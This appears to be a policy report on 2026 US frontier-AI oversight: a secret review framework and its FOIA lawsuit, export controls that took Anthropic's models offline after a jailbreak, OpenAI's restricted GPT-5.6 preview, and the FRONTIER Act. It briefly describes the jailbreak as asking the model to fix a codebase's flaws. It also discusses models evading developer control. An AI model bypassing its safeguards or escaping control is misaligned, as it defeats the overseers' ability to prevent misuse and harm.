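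These are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, and perhaps the partners' names, but much weaker reasons to hide how a company applies, how long officials take, who signs off on a review, or what qualifies an organisation as a partner. Many of the critics accept this distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, organised a letter to Trump with the Center for Democracy and Technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations signed it, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accept that the government may have legitimate grounds to withhold parts of the framework, but insist that it publish the framework's standards, structure and operating details.

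The signatories' main economic argument was that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench them. A company that has read the rules can plan its launches around the review and design its tests to fit the rules. Three of the biggest developers could also suggest changes to the draft. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

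For now, this disadvantage is probably minor for most small firms. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and those companies would have little use for its rules. Firms just behind the leaders have the most to lose, because their next model might qualify. Businesses that use AI also have a stake. A security company chosen as a trusted partner would get weeks of access to a model that its competitors could not buy, and those competitors would not know why officials had chosen that company.

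Secrecy could also undermine the review itself. Semafor reported that industry figures worried companies not briefed on the framework would stay out because they didn't know enough about it. A compulsory rule can work even if companies dislike it, but a voluntary one can work only if they know what they are agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate the most important technology in the world. The risk to the review seems to be the strongest objection to secrecy, because it matters even to people who care only about security and not about fair competition.

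Several bills in Congress would make some form of federal review compulsory, and the framework is the closest thing to a trial run of such a review. Because its text is unpublished, legislators can't tell which parts worked or whether companies found the 30 days too long.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, subject to nine exemptions. It sued on 1 September after the agencies produced nothing. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the review as a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that nobody can judge whether officials pick trusted partners on merit or out of favouritism. The organisation wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the legal authority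 for the review. It said it was not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold.

The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), its list of the records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. A document that short has little room for precise definitions or test procedures, which is consistent with reports that the main terms were vague even to the companies in the meeting.

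The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and exemption 5 covers privileged communications such as internal deliberations and legal advice. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The framework may repeat some classified details of the benchmark, or officials may have classified it after the remark. If it only repeats some classified details, officials could normally black them out and release the rest, but the government said that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

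Exemption 5 also seems poorly suited to the framework. It usually protects discussion before a decision, and courts are less willing to apply it to rules that an agency has adopted. The White House had called the framework complete and shown it to companies outside the government. The exemption better suits another item on the list, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. Bot Mutiny reports that the list describes the draft as including discussion of legal authorities with government lawyers. Officials evidently considered what powers they had, but their conclusion is not public.

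Protect Democracy asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up disclosure. As of 4 December 2026, the court had not publicly ruled on that request or on the exemptions.

### The framework since August

Developers gave the government early access to some models while officials were still writing the framework. Google said on 21 July that it had done so with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Both cases predate the finished framework, so they don't show how it works.

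The public record does not show which models, if any, went through the review in the months after 1 August, how long officials took, or whether any developer changed anything as a result. Protect Democracy alleged in September that new models were going through the review but named none. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers during an American review suggests that some review was under way, but doesn't establish that officials were using the August framework.

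Officials had also told the companies on 4 August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. Whether or not they did, the text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the government was defending that secrecy in court at the end of October. There is no public sign of a revised version.

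By then the White House had changed its approach. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on their own controls and outside auditors. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny Trump had ordered in June. When officials met the signatories in early December, they set dates for board reviews, auditors and internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

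## The government's interventions in the Anthropic and OpenAI releases of June 2026

The government intervened in two major releases in June 2026, before officials had finished the review framework that Trump's order called for. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners at the White House's request. Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

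### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

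Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around some of its safeguards. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing Fable on its own initiative or at the government's request, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

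Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those involved. Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific.

Anthropic and the administration describe Friday, 12 June, differently. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he refused. In both accounts, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal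 and didn't get one. The accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew about the threat when it declined.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

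### How an export control reached American users

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad without a licence. Commerce's regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A chip design company may therefore need a licence to show a design to a foreign engineer it employs in Texas.

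Lutnick applied this idea to the use of an AI model. His letter covered every foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens and permanent residents could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, which may send it prompts automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to control access through these connections too. No developer could have solved these problems in an evening, so the restriction on foreigners cut off Americans as well.

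Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, since American customers who lose a product are likely to complain. But the company seems to have had reason enough to be cautious, because the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter can take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter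 to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

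The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers may not have received an export. A model's weights are fairly clearly technology, but they stay on the developer's computers when someone uses the model online, and the user receives only an answer to a prompt. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many representatives thought BIS did not yet have this power.

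One argument for the government is that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out. If those items include equipment and software for cyberattacks, some of a model's answers could qualify as technology. That argument might cover a piece of attack code, but it is hard to see how it covers a translated recipe, and Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole.

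Another possible argument is that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that this argument would probably fail. The deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

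Even if access counts as an export, a rule about hostile military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users abroad. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but says that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent. Officials could answer that spies can pose as ordinary users, but the same reasoning would justify restricting nearly any useful online service.

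On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences. That may be right for the military intelligence regulation, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question about the 2018 act.

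Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies, so the lawsuit may not settle whether the government can impose such controls again.

### What officials feared

The administration published no technical evidence for its decision. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites Reuters's finding that Lutnick's letter pointed to possible exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion is unclear. Anthropic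 disputed the suspicion and said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique in much less alarming terms, as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

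If these tests are right, attackers lost very little when Fable went offline, since they could have used other models for the same work. But the tests cover only the examples in the report. Officials who saw the safeguards fail on a minor request might reasonably have worried that the same method would work on a dangerous one. Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards only on requests of this harmless kind. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this claim, and outsiders can't check it without the report.

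Kessler denied that Jassy's warning had decided the matter, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. The government had only about a day between Jassy's calls and the order, which is not long for a careful evaluation. When representatives pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing center in another part of Commerce. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government could resolve this discrepancy by publishing CAISI's assessment, with any dangerous details removed.

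### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. They had been under the restriction for two weeks and may have included people the company needed to fix the problem. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

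Mythos came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that the talks had produced significant progress, but he did not describe the safeguards or the progress. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

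Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, even though Anthropic considers the problem it fixes minor.

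Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, with Anthropic staff helping the testers.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let the government test the fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
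- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continues work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have discussed the jailbreak's severity more precisely on 12 June.

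### OpenAI's limited preview

The government intervened in OpenAI's release while Fable was still offline. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

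The preview began on Friday, 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman used stronger wording in a memo to employees, writing that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. It adds that the government had approved the first users and that OpenAI expected to expand the list the following week.

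The limit applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol, the largest, was OpenAI's best model yet at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the government's interest in it is understandable. The case for holding back Terra, the mid-sized version, is weaker because OpenAI described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which people could already use. However, Terra also showed gains on a cyber test when it had more time to reason.

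Even Sol did not reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. So besides the government's request, the company had some safety reasons of its own for starting small.

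Public accounts don't describe the government demanding any change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips for automated jailbreak searches, and it planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the general launch. The public release came 13 days after the preview began, so the government's request may have delayed it little beyond the time those tests needed.

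Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. OpenAI wrote publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from customers and cyber defenders.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Many people in the industry thought the government had started licensing models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "informal" licensing and complained that it had no consistent rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, asked for a formal process to replace one-off decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*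 (2026).

The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. It repeated this in July, after CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cyber programmes (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

The two June cases differed in ways that matter for this dispute.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
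|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A binding letter under export law | A request from two White House offices |
| When it acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None made public |
| Who could use the models during the restriction | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then over 100 listed organizations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners approved by the government |
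| Time until the restriction ended | 18 days | 13 days |
| Published criteria for ending it | None | None |

The government subjected Anthropic to licensing, so "voluntary" is the wrong word for its case. Lutnick demanded that the company apply for an "individually-validated license", and when he lifted the controls he wrote that his department had worked with it to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Unlike pre-clearance, the licensing applied to two models already on the market and officially concerned only foreign users.

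OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, and no public document shows that the company would have broken a rule by launching on its own schedule. But it received the request while the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, were offline. Officials had sought a voluntary withdrawal from Anthropic for only a day before using their legal powers. When a representative later asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A company that hears this from the head of the export control agency will probably treat a request almost as an instruction.

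Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up what score, safeguard or type of customer would satisfy the government, or had a published way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "almost vibes-based system". Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case they ended up with export controls too.

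Without criteria, nobody can easily tell caution from favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. The request to OpenAI nine days later makes it less likely that the government acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic, since OpenAI had no similar dispute with the administration. It does not explain why Anthropic got a legal order and OpenAI a request, although the simplest reason may be that GPT-5.6 was not out yet and Altman agreed.

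Some of the criticism was exaggerated. Khan said in late June that the administration had caused an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but the public record shows restrictions on only two developers, and both had released their models by 9 July. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable before launch, but the government had only helped test it. Testers under the voluntary agreements don't clear models, and Anthropic had no formal clearance when Amazon's report reached the White House.

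### Later releases

In early July, officials and the companies were negotiating voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who gets access at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Google's early sharing of 3.5 Flash Cyber that month suggests that developers had begun to routinely involve the government before launch. Forlini mentions no order or customer list in that case.

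It is unclear whether officials handled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon as they had handled GPT-5.6. A limited first release would not show that they did, because developers also stage releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model in April. The clearest evidence would be a government request or government approval of particular customers. In June, the public learned of both mainly from leaked letters, a staff memo and the companies' own announcements.

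## The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, with no deadline or published criteria for ending the restriction. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which six House members introduced in July, would give the Secretary of Commerce explicit power to stop a dangerous model, subject to time limits and a hearing. It would also turn much of what the state laws require into federal duties and add outside verifiers for the largest companies. Developers could still release a model without anyone's approval. As of 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, which lapses in early January.

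### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. It would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is nearly seven times the center's current funding.

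Most of the opposition concerned state law. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said this would cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

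*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the critics of preemption, and two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Representative Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

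In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but net-negative as written because it displaced so much state law. How bad the trade would have been depends on what one expects the states to do. Current state laws mostly require companies to publish documents, and the draft included similar federal requirements. But it would also have stopped states from passing stricter rules on model development for three years, during which the technology could change a great deal.

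A single bill on all these subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, and the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

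### Who has to comply

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
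| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Frontier AI framework; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates. AI spending means the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and testing AI. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month.

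The June draft measured company size only by the previous year's revenue, and a developer with $50 million or less had no duties as a frontier developer. The July bill drops that minimum, so a company with no sales has some duties if it trains a big enough model. Using spending in the higher tiers also makes sense, because a new laboratory can spend billions of dollars on a model before it has many customers.

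The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system, and this official can raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The definition of an affiliate may contain a mistake. Read literally, it covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a laboratory owned directly by a rich parent company might leave its parent's revenue out of the calculation. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, and the definition would be easy to fix.

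### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
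- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This is close to California's definition. The July bill is somewhat broader than the June draft on cyber threats, the danger that caused the alarm over Claude Mythos, because the June draft's list of weapons did not include cyber weapons.

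The words "single incident" exclude a lot of harm. If criminals used a model for 100 separate attacks that each did $20 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold. Falling share prices also don't count as property damage, so a model could cause a stock market crash that destroyed far more than $1 billion in wealth without causing a catastrophe as the bill defines it.

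### What a developer must do before release

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and outsiders' role in those assessments. A developer in the lowest tier wouldn't have to write a framework, so the part of its report on assessments under a framework could be empty.

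Publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, so a developer that had sold access to a model for a year might need a new report before letting people download it. For a staged release to partners under a duty of confidentiality, the developer could delay the public report for security reasons if it sent the report to the Under Secretary on or before the day of the release.

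None of this requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so it could publish its report and open the model to the public at the same time. The rule closest to a licence is the registration rule, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. As in New York, the statement describes only the company, and the bill does not provide for officials to approve the model.

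A large developer must also publish a framework that includes the danger thresholds it uses, and comply with it. The company can change its framework and publish its justification up to 30 days later, which is nearly the same loophole as in California's law.

The Under Secretary could make frameworks stricter, because the bill calls for federal rules on their minimum content within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary might try to require particular danger thresholds, but a company could argue that the rules may only list the subjects a framework must address. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would support the company's argument.

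Once a year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Like the Illinois audit, this audit tests only whether a company follows its own rules.

### Internal use and incidents

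Under the bill, a large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model internally, and the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But internal use does not count as deployment and requires no transparency report, so a company could use a powerful new model for a year without telling the public.

Any frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

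The bill's list of incidents is more useful than the states' list because it includes near misses. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 probably fell outside California's definition but would probably count as a loss of control under the bill. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a developer might argue that a model in a badly designed test was never out of control.

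Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But reporting an escape after it happens does little to prevent it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. He also wanted a committee to work on the bill in September.

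### Independent verification organizations

The largest developers would face a second kind of outside review. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which is harder to judge than whether the developer followed them. The June draft had combined both assessments in one IVO review.

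To get a licence, an IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and its staff's qualifications. The developer would then hire an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and employees. The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not see a bad report first and negotiate changes to it.

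If the report recommends corrections, the process continues as follows:

1. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do.
2. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. The developer sends the key findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the corrections. The developer could reply that it disagreed, let the IVO record an unfavourable opinion, and release its next model. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and the public would see a redacted report, which would at least damage the developer's reputation. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it's unclear whether the developer or the IVO would have to take the corrective action.

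An IVO doesn't approve individual models either. Its reports are six months apart, so a company could release several models between them. If an IVO decided that new information invalidated its earlier conclusion that a developer's safeguards were adequate, it would have to report this within seven days. The developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write a testing method into law. Under the bill, competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could remove those that performed badly. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified did not reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses and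 partly offset their interest in pleasing the companies that pay them.

The bill gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, although Fathom describes them as accountable for real-world outcomes. After a catastrophe, people could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion could not sue. Without some immunity, insurers probably wouldn't cover IVOs and nobody would do the job. But losing a licence is a small punishment for carelessness that contributes to a disaster.

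The reviews would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 30 June. Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO that day, existing developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. The bill authorises no budget for the Under Secretary's office beyond the registration fees, although licensing IVOs and checking their work would need expert staff.

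### When a catastrophic risk is acceptable

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, so a developer can meet the standard even if its model carries a known risk of mass death.

The bill gives no formula, but the obvious way to apply this test is to compare expected values. Suppose that a model, even with its safeguards, has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does $200 billion of damage, and that the developer expects the model to produce $10 billion in benefits. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. They would remain acceptable unless the chance of the attack exceeded 5%, because the expected loss would then be more than $10 billion.

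Some weighing of this kind is hard to avoid, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, including ones that could help cure diseases. Gary Marcus proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023, but he wanted outside scientists to check the developer's argument before release.

The test in the bill favours release in several ways. All of a model's benefits count, while harms count only if they could reach the catastrophic threshold, so widespread fraud would not count against a model. The developer knows most about the benefits and has reason to be optimistic about them, while the chance of an unprecedented disaster is mostly guesswork. The people who would die in an attack may also get few of the benefits. The bill doesn't tell an IVO how to compare lives with money.

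### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover frontier developers of every size. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The process has these steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and, if there is time, first gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days.
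2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

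The deadlines are tight for the government as well. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. But a final order can be renewed any number of times, so a restriction could last for years.

An order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. Congress would get a copy within three days. Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June. The public might still not hear of a provisional order, because the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions.

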